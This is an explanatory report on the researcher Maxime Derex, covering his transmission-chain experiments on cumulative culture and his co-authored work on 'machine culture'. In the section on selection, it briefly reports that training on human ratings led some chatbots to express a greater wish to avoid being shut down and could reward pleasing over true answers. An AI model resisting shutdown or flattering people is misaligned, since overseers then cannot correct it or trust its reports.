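# Maxime Derex: career, experiments on cultural evolution, and work on artificial intelligence

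## Training, research posts and collaborators

Maxime Derex is a research scientist at the CNRS, the French national research organisation. He belongs to the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (IAST) and also works at the Toulouse School of Economics. He uses mostly laboratory experiments to study how people come to have technologies that none of them could have invented alone. Volunteers solve a puzzle or build something, other volunteers see the result and continue from it, and Derex measures whether the product improves. IAST places this work between evolutionary anthropology and psychology in its staff profile, *Maxime Derex*.

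Derex's name comes up in debates about AI because people now learn from machines as well as from each other. A language model learns from what people have written, and people then read and reuse what it produces, so it takes part in the kind of copying that Derex had been studying between humans. Since 2023 he has co-written several papers on this, beginning with *Machine culture*, which has fifteen authors according to the publication list of UT Capitole, the Toulouse university. Nearly everything he has published on AI is joint work. A small exception is *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026), an encyclopedia entry for MIT Press, in which he ends by suggesting that human culture could serve as a model for building more adaptive artificial systems.

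### The basic concepts

Cultural evolution is the study of how socially transmitted information (skills, beliefs, tools, norms) varies, spreads, and survives or disappears. For example, households in a village cook the same soup differently, some versions taste better or are easier to remember, and children pick up the version they grew up with. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, call these three features variation, differential fitness and inheritance, the same three as in Darwin's theory of evolution.

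Inheritance here means social learning, which is learning from other people's behaviour or its products rather than from one's own trial and error. A child who learns to tie a bowline by watching a parent is learning socially, and so is someone who takes a finished knot apart to see how it was tied. Derex and Brand, in *Studying long-term evolutionary processes over short time scales* (2025), separate reverse engineering, where the learner has only the finished object, from imitation, where the learner sees how someone made it, and from teaching, where the other person actively helps. They also use the example of the bowline, which teachers explain by describing the end of the rope as a rabbit that comes out of its burrow, goes round a tree and goes back down. This is much easier to remember than a list of finger movements.

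Payoff-biased learning is copying whoever appears to have been most successful, as when a gardener switches to the fertiliser of the neighbour with the biggest tomatoes. Neither of them needs to know why the fertiliser works, and the neighbour may simply have better soil. In principle, such copying can keep good changes and drop bad ones even if nobody understands what causes the difference, and much of Derex's work centres on this possibility. Other researchers think that people must also reason about causes to get very far. Derex treats it as an open question whether cumulative culture depends on such reasoning or merely benefits from it.

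Cumulative culture is the improvement of cultural traits over generations until they exceed what one person could invent alone. The smartphone is one example. Researchers often compare the process to a ratchet because each useful change stays in place while people add the next one. Improvements can also be lost. Derex's encyclopedia entry includes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2004 argument that population changes in Tasmania led people to lose complex tools their ancestors had made.

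That definition requires that the product improve from one set of participants to the next, and that it end up better than anything a single person could have made. Some critics want experimenters to check the second requirement by giving a lone participant as much time as a whole group. If four people in a row get 25 minutes each, the lone participant should get 100. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) doubt that this comparison is fair, because the lone participant gets faster with practice and forgets less between attempts, but may also get bored. They add that the real claim concerns what an isolated person could achieve in a whole lifetime, which no experiment can test. Experiments can therefore show improvement across generations and some of its causes, but the evidence that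 no one could do this alone has to come mainly from outside the laboratory.

The "people in a row" design is a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant, or group of participants, receives the output of the one before and passes on its own. The children's game of Telephone is an example. Each step counts as a generation, so a generation in these studies may last 25 minutes. The main alternative is the closed group, whose members work on the same task at the same time and can look at each other's solutions, which lets researchers see whom people choose to copy. Chains are closer to real inheritance but more fragile, since a single participant who ignores or misreads the previous solution can wipe out everything passed down so far.

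### From models to experiments

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the chain method in 1932, long before the field that now uses it existed. He passed folk tales and reports of sporting events from one English participant to the next. The texts got shorter and lost detail, and participants replaced supernatural episodes that made no sense to them with more familiar events. Other psychologists used the method for about two decades, and then it largely went out of fashion.

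The field of cultural evolution began with mathematics. From the 1970s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman applied equations from population genetics to traits that people learn from parents, other elders or peers. Their 1981 book and a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave the field its formal framework. Theorists could use such models to work out, for example, that copying others is useful when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up, but not so fast that other people's behaviour is already out of date. Copying is also useful when learning on one's own takes a lot of effort or risk.

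The models could not show whether people actually behave like this. In 2008, Mesoudi and Whiten complained that the field "sorely lacks empirical studies" of its own assumptions, and cited economics as an example of what it was missing. Economists had long assumed that players were self-interested. Then they had real people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People did not play selfishly, and theorists had to reconsider their assumption.

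A study of handaxes illustrates what an experiment can add to a model. People cannot see a difference in size of less than about 3 percent, so modellers assumed that someone copying a handaxe as exactly as possible would still make it up to 3 percent too large or too small, at random. Over many separate chains of copying, the average size should then stay the same while the chains drift apart. (If every error in that range is equally likely, the sizes will have a standard deviation of about 5.5 percent after ten copies.) Kempe and colleagues had participants resize pictures of handaxes to match the previous person's, and the chains did drift apart, at a rate that fits an error of 3.43 percent. But when other researchers had people make clay figurines by hand, the error was 8 percent for experts and 15 percent for everyone else. The modellers had used a single figure for all people and had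 not included the errors that come from making an object by hand.

Derex dates the field's turn to experiments to the early 2000s in the 2024 paper and to "around the 2010s" in the encyclopedia entry. Both dates seem fair, since the first studies appeared in the early 2000s and transmission chains became common some years later, about when Derex was starting a doctorate.

An experimental session lasts about an hour, so the task must be too hard to solve in a few tries but easy enough that participants improve within the session. It should also be unfamiliar, or participants will rely on what they already know. Researchers have used tasks involving paper aeroplanes, knots, stone flakes and virtual totem poles. Derex and Brand acknowledge that most real technology is more complicated than this. They also raise a problem for research on payoff-biased learning, which is that experimenters usually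 show participants a score. Outside the laboratory, a person choosing which canoe to copy has no score and must first decide whether a good canoe is fast, roomy or durable, a step that participants skip when they copy the top scorer.

### Montpellier

Derex received a master's degree in evolutionary biology and ecology in 2010 and a doctorate in evolutionary biology in 2013, both from the University of Montpellier II, according to his CV on IAST's *Maxime Derex* page. The earliest item in his list of *publications* is a 2010 paper, with Doris Gomez as first author, on whether the European treefrog, which is nocturnal, uses colour vision to choose a mate.

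By 2013 Derex had moved from studying frogs to studying people. His main co-authors in Montpellier were Michel Raymond and Bernard Godelle. Raymond is a research director in human evolutionary biology, and on CNRS's *Michel Raymond* page he lists cultural evolution first among his interests, ahead of subjects such as handedness and aesthetic preferences. Godelle's work seems more theoretical, judging by Rankless' *Bernard Godelle*, a bibliometric profile whose most frequent topics are genetic dynamics, plant and animal studies, and the game theory of cooperation. Researchers in this department could treat human culture as one more evolving system, and Derex's first experiments reflect that approach.

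Two of Derex's papers came out in 2013. One, written with Godelle and Raymond and published in *Evolution*, was about whether learners need to see how someone made a thing or only the finished thing. The other, written with Godelle, Raymond and Marie-Pauline Beugin and published in *Nature*, tested whether larger groups sustain more complex culture. Derex explained it on the Nature podcast. Andersson and Read published a criticism of it, which Derex, Beugin and colleagues answered in 2014. Derex kept publishing with Raymond and Godelle until 2015, by which time he had left for the United States.

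### Arizona

Derex then held a postdoctoral position at Arizona State University, in the Institute of Human Origins and the School of Human Evolution and Social Change. The position ran from 2013 to 2017 according to his IAST CV, but from 2014 to 2017 according to his own website.

Derex's collaborator there was Robert Boyd, who wrote the 1985 book with Richerson. Boyd is an anthropologist, but his first degree was in physics and his doctorate in ecology, according to the National Academy of Sciences, of which he is a member. He taught at Duke, Emory and UCLA and, according to Edge's *Robert Boyd*, has been at Arizona State since 2012. He and Richerson had spent decades building population models of culture, which experimenters wanted to test.

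Derex and Boyd soon tested some of this. In 2015 they published the totem-pole experiment, in which players at networked computers combine simple resources into tools, and those tools into further tools. Derex was still using the task nine years later. In 2016 they published a paper on groups whose members are only partly in contact with each other, and in 2018, with Charles Perreault, they examined how finely a population should be divided. All three papers concern population structure, meaning the size of a population and who can learn from whom within it. Derex and Boyd kept collaborating after the job ended, and Boyd was still a co-author in 2025.

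### Exeter

From 2017 to 2019 Derex held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant that pays researchers to work in another country, at the University of Exeter in Britain. His project was called *Experimental Programme Investigating Cumulative Culture* (EPICC). In its summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, he set out to study what people need cognitively to produce and pass on innovations, how population structure affects cultural accumulation, and how the environment affects the rate of innovation. The research on population structure continued his Arizona work, and the cognitive research led to his best-known claim, about causal understanding.

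Alex Mesoudi was the main collaborator at this stage and, unlike Boyd, had an experimental background. He co-wrote the 2008 review and had been running transmission-chain experiments since at least 2004. In one of them, he and his colleagues found that people pass on information about social relationships more accurately than comparable information about other things. He and Derex wrote a review of population structure in 2020, and they wrote the 2024 paper on experimental designs with Pierce Edmiston and Gary Lupyan, two psychologists from Wisconsin.

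### Toulouse

Derex joined the CNRS in 2019 and has been in Toulouse since. An important collaborator there is the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who has worked with him on both cultural evolution and artificial intelligence. Bonnefon co-wrote the 2019 paper on the causal understanding experiment with Derex, Boyd and Mesoudi, which brought together colleagues from Derex's last three employers. Bonnefon also co-wrote *Machine culture*.

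In Toulouse, Derex's emphasis also shifted towards what can go wrong with copying. From March 2022 he coordinated OPTILEARN, a 48-month project to which the French National Research Agency (ANR) gave 346,763 euros. In ANR's project summary, *Uncovering and mitigating the detrimental effects of social learning*, Derex calls social learning "a double-edged sword". It spreads good solutions and gives people something to build on, but people who have seen a solution explore less, so a group can get stuck with a mediocre one. He planned to measure how strong this effect is and test whether it depends on the kind of problem and whether a different group structure could weaken it.

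In a 2025 paper with Bonnefon, Boyd, Mesoudi and Richard McElreath, Derex applied the same concern to theories. According to the paper's title, social learning preserves "both useful and useless" ones. In the newest article on the Toulouse list, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 with Ali Seyhun Saral and Paula Ibáñez de Aldecoa, he returned to the question of the 2019 experiment, which is what copying and causal reasoning each contribute when technology improves.

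## Experiments with people on how technology improves

### Group size

In the 2013 *Nature* experiment, Derex, Beugin, Godelle and Raymond tested the idea behind Henrich's argument about Tasmania, that a small population is more likely to lose a complex skill. They recruited 366 male students, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched videos of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, then built one or the other in each of 15 rounds. Nets earned more points but were harder to make, according to a *Nature* news story that Madan reposted. After each round, players saw the scores of the others in their group and could watch, step by step, how one of them had made the tool.

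Larger groups were less likely to lose either skill, improved both more, and more often kept both. This is one of at least five experiments, from four research groups, that have found some benefit from larger groups.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A group of 16 has eight times as many chances as a pair to include someone who still makes nets, so it should keep the net more often even if group size has no effect on how well anyone learns. Andersson and Read calculated that the larger groups had kept the net less often than these extra chances would predict, and inferred that each member of a large group was less able to make a net.

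Derex and the same three co-authors objected in *Derex et al. reply* (2014) that this calculation works only if group members act independently of each other. They instead estimated a probability of 0.80 that a player with no group would end the game making arrowheads. Both members of a pair would then do so 64 percent of the time, and all the members of a group of 16 less than 3 percent of the time. In the experiment, nobody was making nets by the last round in 8 of the pairs, 5 of the groups of four, 2 of the groups of eight and 1 of the groups of 16. These counts are close to the predictions (combined P = 0.79). However, this calculation also multiplies individual probabilities as if the players were independent, so the team's objection applies at least partly to its own calculation.

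The team also wrote that individuals in larger groups were more likely to make nets, but this trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). The safer conclusion is that a larger group contains more people who might preserve a skill. The team accepted that this could explain the whole effect, and pointed out that it is the main mechanism in the theory they were testing.

In *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, Read and Andersson (2020) extended their criticism to the theory itself. Henrich's model relies on larger populations being more likely to contain very skilled people. But a population of only 500 should already have ten people in the top 2 percent, so a lack of skilled people probably isn't why hunter-gatherers' tools are simple. Read and Andersson think that people make complex tools when the effort is worth it, which depends on how risky their food supply is and how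 often they move. Supporters of the group-size hypothesis, including Derex, reply that the number of people who share information matters, rather than the census population. Read and Andersson say that tool complexity does not follow that number either. The 2013 experiment can't be used to settle the disagreement because its largest groups had 16 people.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) reported a contrary result in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. Their participants built paper planes, and the smaller populations improved the most.

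### Who can learn from whom

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the group size at six and varied only who could see whose work. In their game, 144 students in Montpellier combined three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 tries and earned money according to their total score.

The six starting ingredients belonged to two types, which the players did not know about. Each type had one ingredient worth 6, one worth 8 and one worth 10. The score of a remedy was:

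(1 + 0.5*a*) × (sum of the three values) / *b*

Here *a* is 0, 1 or 2 for a remedy with one, two or three different ingredients, and *b* is 1 if the ingredients are all of the same type and 2 otherwise. Using all three ingredients of one type therefore scores 2 × 24 = 48, the best possible result at the start. Mixing both 10s with an 8 scores only 28.

Since there were two types, there were two remedies worth 48. One gave the player a new ingredient, A1, and the other gave B1. The best remedy with A1 led to A2, which led to A3, and the B path worked the same way. To get further, a player needed both A3 and B3. But every remedy containing A1 got a bonus of 43.2 points, so a player who had A1 lost points by going back to look for B1.

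In the fully connected groups, all six players saw each other's remedies after every try. In the partially connected groups, players worked in pairs for the first 36 tries. After that, one player at a time joined another pair for three tries and then returned to their own.

Of the 12 fully connected groups, 6 found A3 and 4 found B3, but none found both. Of the 12 partially connected groups, 7 found both and combined them. The fully connected groups led early on but stopped improving after only 35 tries on average. Payoff-biased learning explains both results. Players took up a useful new ingredient within two tries almost 70 percent of the time, so a fully connected group soon converged on one path and had no reason to leave it.

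Isolation helps only if the pairs happen to take different paths. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path, so their visitors brought nothing new.

Remedies were also easy to copy in this game. Derex and Boyd expect that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose more skills, and that a middle level of contact would be best. A middle level was best in the theoretical model in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), where complexity was highest when the population was neither fully mixed nor split into many small parts.

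The kind of problem also matters. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, players searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to players being able to jump to any point on the map at any time. In the remedy game, as in most technology, people can't make later inventions until they have earlier ones.

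### The wheel experiment

Players in these games could copy whatever scored well, and nobody tested whether they understood why it did. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi tested for this understanding in 2019. Supporters of the "cognitive niche" hypothesis think people have complex technology because they are unusually good at reasoning about causes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich defend the "cultural niche" hypothesis, arguing that a good bow is too complicated for anyone to work out and that people developed it by keeping small improvements over generations, often without knowing why they worked.

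The task was to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight of about 100 grams that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels. According to a CNRS press release, two things affect the speed. Weights close to the axis lower the wheel's moment of inertia, which makes it easier to spin, and a higher centre of mass gives it more acceleration. A player can't maximise both, because raising the centre of mass means moving weight away from the axis.

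The first student in a chain, in Lille, set four sliders on a computer. An experimenter moved the weights on the wheel to match and released it, and the screen then showed its average speed. After five tries, the student took a test of causal understanding with ten pairs of wheels. For each pair, the student had to say which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

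The second student never met the first, but could see the first student's last two wheels and how fast those wheels had gone. The second student then had five tries, took the same test, and left two wheels for the third. The chain ended with the fifth student. All of them knew their last two wheels would go to the next person, and part of their pay depended on how well that person did, so they had a reason to finish with good wheels.

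The team ran 14 of these chains. On the last try, wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour (about 29 seconds per metre) in the first generation and 145.7 metres per hour (about 25 seconds per metre) in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel did about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap in four steps. Scores on the test of understanding went from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10, where guessing would give about 3.3. The estimated change in understanding was between −0.34 and +0.25 points per generation, so a gain of up to one correct answer over the whole chain is still possible, though that would be small compared with the improvement in the wheels.

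Most of the students' wheels had their centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, so the students were not choosing at random. The team wrote that such intuitions "certainly accelerated" the improvement, but could not tell whether they came from schooling, experience with similar objects or a built-in sense of physics. The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that the wheels got better without the students getting better at predicting which wheel would win. It does not show that people improve technology blindly, since the students had useful hunches.

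### Passing on theories

In a second set of 14 chains, students also wrote a theory for the next person, in at most 340 characters, starting with "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Understanding hardly changed either, although the last generation did slightly better on the test than the last generation without theories.

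This was probably because most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only 6 got one that covered both. The other 18 got an irrelevant theory.

The theories did change what people tried. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while those who had read about the centre of mass put the top and right weights far out. Each group did better on test questions about the factor it had read about and worse on the others.

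A theory might make people overlook the other factor, or it might stop them from trying wheels that would reveal it. To separate these explanations, the team looked at students who had received no theory but had happened to build only balanced wheels. They too understood inertia better than the centre of mass, which suggests that the lack of variety was enough to cause the effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the team had not planned the analysis. The theories were also not random, and a student who received one about inertia probably inherited compact wheels with it, which could have caused some of the effect on their own.

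This narrowing did not make the wheels worse, because knowing more about one factor made up for knowing less about the other. A bow has many more features, and the team expects that a theory about one of them would not make up for ignorance of the rest.

In the 2025 paper on useful and useless theories, Derex and his co-authors attribute the survival of both kinds to the way a theory narrows what people try. A person who tries only the wheels that a theory recommends is unlikely to find one that would refute it.

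### The dispute over reasoning

In Lyon, Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment and came to a different conclusion. They think technology improves because individuals have technical reasoning, an ability to reason without words about the physical properties of objects and to apply what they learn to new situations. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) summarise the Lyon evidence in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. People who worked with the wheel came to understand it better even when nobody passed anything on to them, and people who reproduced a predecessor's wheel also improved their technical reasoning. Osiurak and colleagues also argue that people can't take in a technical principle from someone else without technical reasoning.

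The two sides are partly talking about different things. Derex's team measured whether understanding grows from one generation to the next, and understanding might not grow along a chain even if every student learned something during their own five tries. Technical reasoning is non-verbal by definition, so writing a poor theory doesn't show that a student lacks it. The hunches that Derex's team reported also look a lot like what Osiurak and colleagues mean by technical reasoning.

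In a 2020 reply titled "Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far", Derex and Boyd dispute that reasoning is enough by itself, not that it helps. It is still disputed how much of the improvement comes from reasoning and how much from keeping what works, a question that Derex's 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study also addresses.

Högberg and colleagues also ran the experiment themselves in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains. One third of the chains followed Derex's version with written theories. In another third, an experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning during the task. In the rest, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference. The wheels got faster in all three conditions, by about 0.87 metres per hour with each try, which replicated the main finding about speed.

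Högberg and colleagues' results gave less support to the finding about understanding. They scored each written theory from 0 to 4, and the scores rose by about 0.39 per generation over the first four generations. Participants with better theories also tended to have faster wheels, but scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to either theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. If they are right, understanding may have improved in Lille even though test scores did not.

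This is a fair criticism of the test, but better theories are not clear evidence of better understanding either. Each participant read the previous person's theory before writing one and could have copied it and added a detail, so the theories may have improved in the same way as the wheels. The result also leaves out the fifth generation, whose theories got worse, probably because the participants knew nobody would read them. Participants in all the Gothenburg chains passed on theories, so the experiment did not repeat the condition behind Derex's main claim, in which students saw only wheels and speeds.

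### What short chains can show

Högberg and colleagues also object more broadly that little can be learned from the wheel about how people in the Stone Age came to make bows. Participants moved sliders on a screen, and in Gothenburg many of them did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. A hunter handles materials from childhood and depends on the bow for food. Participants also could not invent anything, because they could only choose among the 20,736 settings of a wheel that someone else had designed.

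Much of this is true of any laboratory task, and it limits some conclusions more than others. Derex's team wanted to know whether a product can improve along a chain while understanding does not. One artificial example is enough to show that it can, if the test of understanding is sound, but it can't show that bows or kayaks developed this way. The 2019 paper's best-supported point is that archaeologists shouldn't treat a complex tool as proof of sophisticated reasoning.

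A chain can improve and still do worse than one person working alone for the same total time. In the 2024 methods paper, Derex and colleagues tested this on 570 students in Wisconsin with the totem-pole task. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Others worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days, starting each with a record of their own discoveries. The chains improved from one generation to the next, as expected, but after 100 minutes in total, the people working alone were ahead by about 285 points (95 percent interval 147 to 423).

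The difference came largely from practice. Everyone had to rebuild the tools in the record before they could invent new ones. By the fourth session, this took participants working alone 3.2 minutes, while the fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes even though they had fewer tools to rebuild. People in chains also did not learn which combinations their predecessors had tried without success.

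Groups working at the same time were also at a disadvantage because their members repeated each other's work. In groups of two, 45 percent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 34 percent in groups of four.

A critic could reasonably say that these chains do not show cumulative culture. Derex and colleagues instead think the result supports their doubt that the comparison is fair.

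The wheel task avoids the rebuilding problem, since anyone can reproduce an inherited wheel by setting four sliders. This makes it a cleaner test of causal understanding but a less realistic model of technology that takes years to learn. In the totem-pole chains, people spent 20 percent of a session rebuilding old tools in the second generation and 35 percent in the fourth. In some theoretical models, this share keeps growing until people spend all their time learning what is already known and progress stops. Chains of four or five people are too short to show whether that happens.

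## The argument that machines take part in culture

### How Derex came to write about AI

Derex's publication list has no paper on AI before 2023, but he had already worked with three people who later wrote about AI with him. He published with Joseph Henrich in 2016, with Bonnefon in 2019 (the wheel experiment), and in 2021 with Alberto Acerbi, who had written a book on cultural evolution in the digital age. All four co-wrote *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in November 2023.

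Levin Brinkmann and Iyad Rahwan, of the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, had the idea for the paper. Seven people prepared the manuscript and share equal credit for it: Bonnefon, Derex and five researchers at the Berlin centre. The remaining eight authors, including Henrich and a researcher at DeepMind, commented on or revised the text.

The Berlin group probably wanted someone who knew the experimental work on cultural evolution, and Bonnefon may have been the link, since he and Derex were both in Toulouse. This is a guess based on the author list. AI still seems to be a sideline for Derex, who doesn't include it in the research interests on his IAST profile, but it is a main theme for the Berlin group. In *Concept 3*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development presents machine culture as one of its guiding concepts and expects future progress to depend on competition between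 "superminds", groups of humans and AI systems working together.

### What the paper claims

Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines". A video feed mediates culture when it determines which human-made videos a person sees, and an image generator generates culture when it produces an image. The definition therefore includes early internet search engines as well as chatbots.

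The argument uses the three Darwinian properties from the start of this report, here called variation, transmission and selection. Earlier changes also affected these properties. Between 1300 and 1600, for example, Europeans acquired gunpowder from China (variation), the printing press (transmission) and a new taste for classical art (selection). According to the paper, intelligent machines are changing all three at once. The paper is a Perspective, an article that argues for a view without reporting new data, and its main table lists "tentative conjectures".

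### Variation

The best example of a machine adding something new is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game was so unusual that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo first learned from human games and improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered strategies that people already used, and found better ones. Nobody can play that many games, so human players start from what earlier players worked out, which limits where they look. Derex's OPTILEARN project is about this limitation. A program that starts from nothing avoids it and can find strategies that are, in the paper's phrase, "culturally alien".

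These strategies become part of human culture only if people learn them, and Go players did. The quality of professionals' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's win. Some of the improvement came from copying, but players also began to make moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's. Researchers graded the moves with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which weakens this evidence because anyone who learned to play more like the machine would get a better grade. The grades are probably still sound, because the program plays much better than any person.

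The paper's examples from science include AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices. Researchers had already extended AlphaGo's methods to other games and to scientific problems, so Brinkmann and colleagues expected machines to keep adding discoveries to human culture.

### Transmission

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the term "cultural model" for a person others learn from. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that chatbots now play this role. A student who asks ChatGPT for help with homework is learning from a machine that learned from human writing. A book also stores what people know, but a chatbot can respond to questions, as a teacher does.

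This could reduce cultural loss. People misremember or misunderstand what they see, and they copy more accurately when someone explains it than when they only watch. A chatbot could give such explanations to anyone at any time, and people have already used language models to help revive endangered languages. But the models work badly in languages with little training text. If speakers of a small language use a chatbot to polish their writing, it may remove what makes that writing distinctive. A bias, such as a model's tendency to refer to nurses as women, can also get stronger each time people pass something on.

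The paper also suggests that machines may lead scientists to pass on more raw data and fewer theories. People compress what they know into short rules, such as scientific theories, because long lists are hard to learn, but machines can handle much more data. After AlphaFold, for instance, scientists might collect more measured protein structures and spend less time on theories of how atoms interact. This resembles the result of the wheel experiment, in which the wheels got faster although the students' theories were mostly poor. Brinkmann and colleagues add that people may still need theories for their own understanding.

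### Selection

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, products or people to show a user. It affects what people copy, even though it doesn't create anything. The paper's example is the "who to follow" feature on X (formerly Twitter), which mostly helped users who were already the most popular. People often copy whoever is popular or successful, and the software now makes part of that choice for them.

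Platforms usually design these systems to keep people engaged, which favours emotional and moralising content. Users then see a lot of outrage and may conclude that others approve of it. The paper attributes this only partly to the software. Early research on "filter bubbles" treated algorithms as the main cause, but later studies found that users' own choices matter too.

Recommender systems change who can learn from whom, which Derex also varied in his experiments on population structure. In the remedy game, fully connected groups settled on one path too early. A system that shows everyone the same popular posts might have a similar effect, while one that separates users into clusters might work more like the partly connected groups. The experiments used groups of six students, so they can't show which effect would be larger on a platform with millions of users.

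People also select machines. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a chatbot's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This can make a chatbot more helpful, but the paper reports that it also led some chatbots to express stronger political views or a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Raters may also prefer a pleasing story to a true one.

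### Risks and research agenda

One risk in the paper is that a few very similar AI models dominate the market and culture becomes less diverse. This could get worse through model collapse, in which developers repeatedly train models on machine-made text until the output narrows to a few types. The opposite risk, which the paper calls a "Tower of Babel" scenario, is that each person has a personalised AI that confirms what they already believe, and people lose a shared picture of the world. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how diverse AI models are and to find out how much diversity is healthy.

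The paper also calls for a way to measure how much of cultural change comes from algorithms. This is difficult because people have always used tools to make and spread culture, so there is no period without tools to compare with. The research agenda includes how a community should decide which values go into an AI model and how anyone could check that the model has learned them. For choosing values, the paper mentions letting people vote on algorithms that make policy.

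The paper calls superhuman artificial general intelligence "a possible existential threat to the human species", while noting that experts disagree about how large the risk is and when it might arrive. Its proposed response draws on cultural evolution. Companies, cities and states compete, and the practices of successful ones spread, so people might arrange this competition to protect human survival and control. This proposal is the weakest part of the paper. It takes up one paragraph and doesn't explain who would arrange the competition, or why groups that keep humans in control would win it.

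### Whether AI slows cumulative culture

In the section on variation, machines are mostly expected to increase it. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), Rahwan and three other researchers, not including Derex, argue instead that generative AI makes people's work more alike, and that this can slow cumulative culture.

They start from Henrich's 2004 model, which is behind the argument about Tasmania. In the model, everyone tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person they can find. Most learners end up worse than that person, by an amount that depends on the typical learning error, α. How much learners differ from each other depends on the spread, β. Culture improves because a few learners happen to become better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies them.

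Zhong and colleagues draw each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail. If there are *N* learners, it follows that the best of them will beat the person they all copied by an average of:

β × (ln *N* + 0.577) − α

AI lowers both α and β, by amounts that depend on how people use it. Someone who uses AI as a complement asks it for suggestions but does most of the work, while someone who uses it as a substitute lets it produce most of the result. In the paper's main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, and substitute use cuts both by half. The table applies these cuts to an invented case with 1,000 learners, α = 3 and β = 1.

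| | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −2.4 | +4.5 |
| AI as a complement | −1.9 | +4.7 |
| AI as a substitute | −1.2 | +2.2 |

Substitute use is the best choice for the average learner, but it halves the group's progress. Complement use is slightly better than no AI here, but would be slightly worse if α were below about 1.9. So even in this model, light use of AI doesn't have to slow culture down.

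In the simulations, populations that used AI as a substitute were ahead at first, and those that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. But people in the simulations also copied each other's AI habits, favouring those of more skilled people. When everyone could copy everyone else, using AI as a substitute took over.

Complement use can prevail over substitute use if the population consists of separate groups. A group of complement users then has time to pull ahead before substitute use reaches it, and its lead prompts other groups to copy it. In one simulation, this worked when 85 percent of contacts were within a person's own group. In a wider set of runs with different settings, it took more than about 90 percent. Derex and Boyd also found that partial isolation helps, but in their work it helps by letting groups discover different things.

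The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI reduces the spread. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence for it. When people have a language model polish their posts, essays or abstracts, the texts become more alike, and it gets harder to predict the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. College admission essays written entirely by language models are also very similar, even when researchers increase the randomness or ask the model to write as different people. This is good evidence about writing but weaker evidence about technology, since two engineers can describe very different designs in the same style.

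Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested Henrich's model directly, and that no experiments have yet examined the long-term effects of AI on social learning. They also point out that people with AI might go through generations faster, so culture could reach a very high level before it stalled. In their simulation, AI only changes how well people copy each other and, unlike AlphaGo, never contributes a discovery of its own. The simulation therefore leaves out the main reason the 2023 paper gives for expecting more variation.

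The 2023 paper already makes part of this argument. It warns about model collapse and about a few models reducing cultural diversity, and its table includes the possibility that machines will crowd out human creativity. It doesn't explain how a loss of variation would slow improvement, or discuss how a habit could help each person while holding back the group. It does suggest competition between groups as a safeguard, and the 2026 simulation is a worked example of that idea for a milder problem than superhuman AI.

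### Open-endedness in Derex's own writing

Zhong and colleagues think heavy use of AI is riskier in open-ended fields, where people keep finding new directions, than in a game like Go, where the aim is to find the best strategy under fixed rules. Derex had made a similar distinction in his single-author paper *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022). The paper appeared in a journal issue about culture in "animals, humans and machines", but its argument is about people and other animals.

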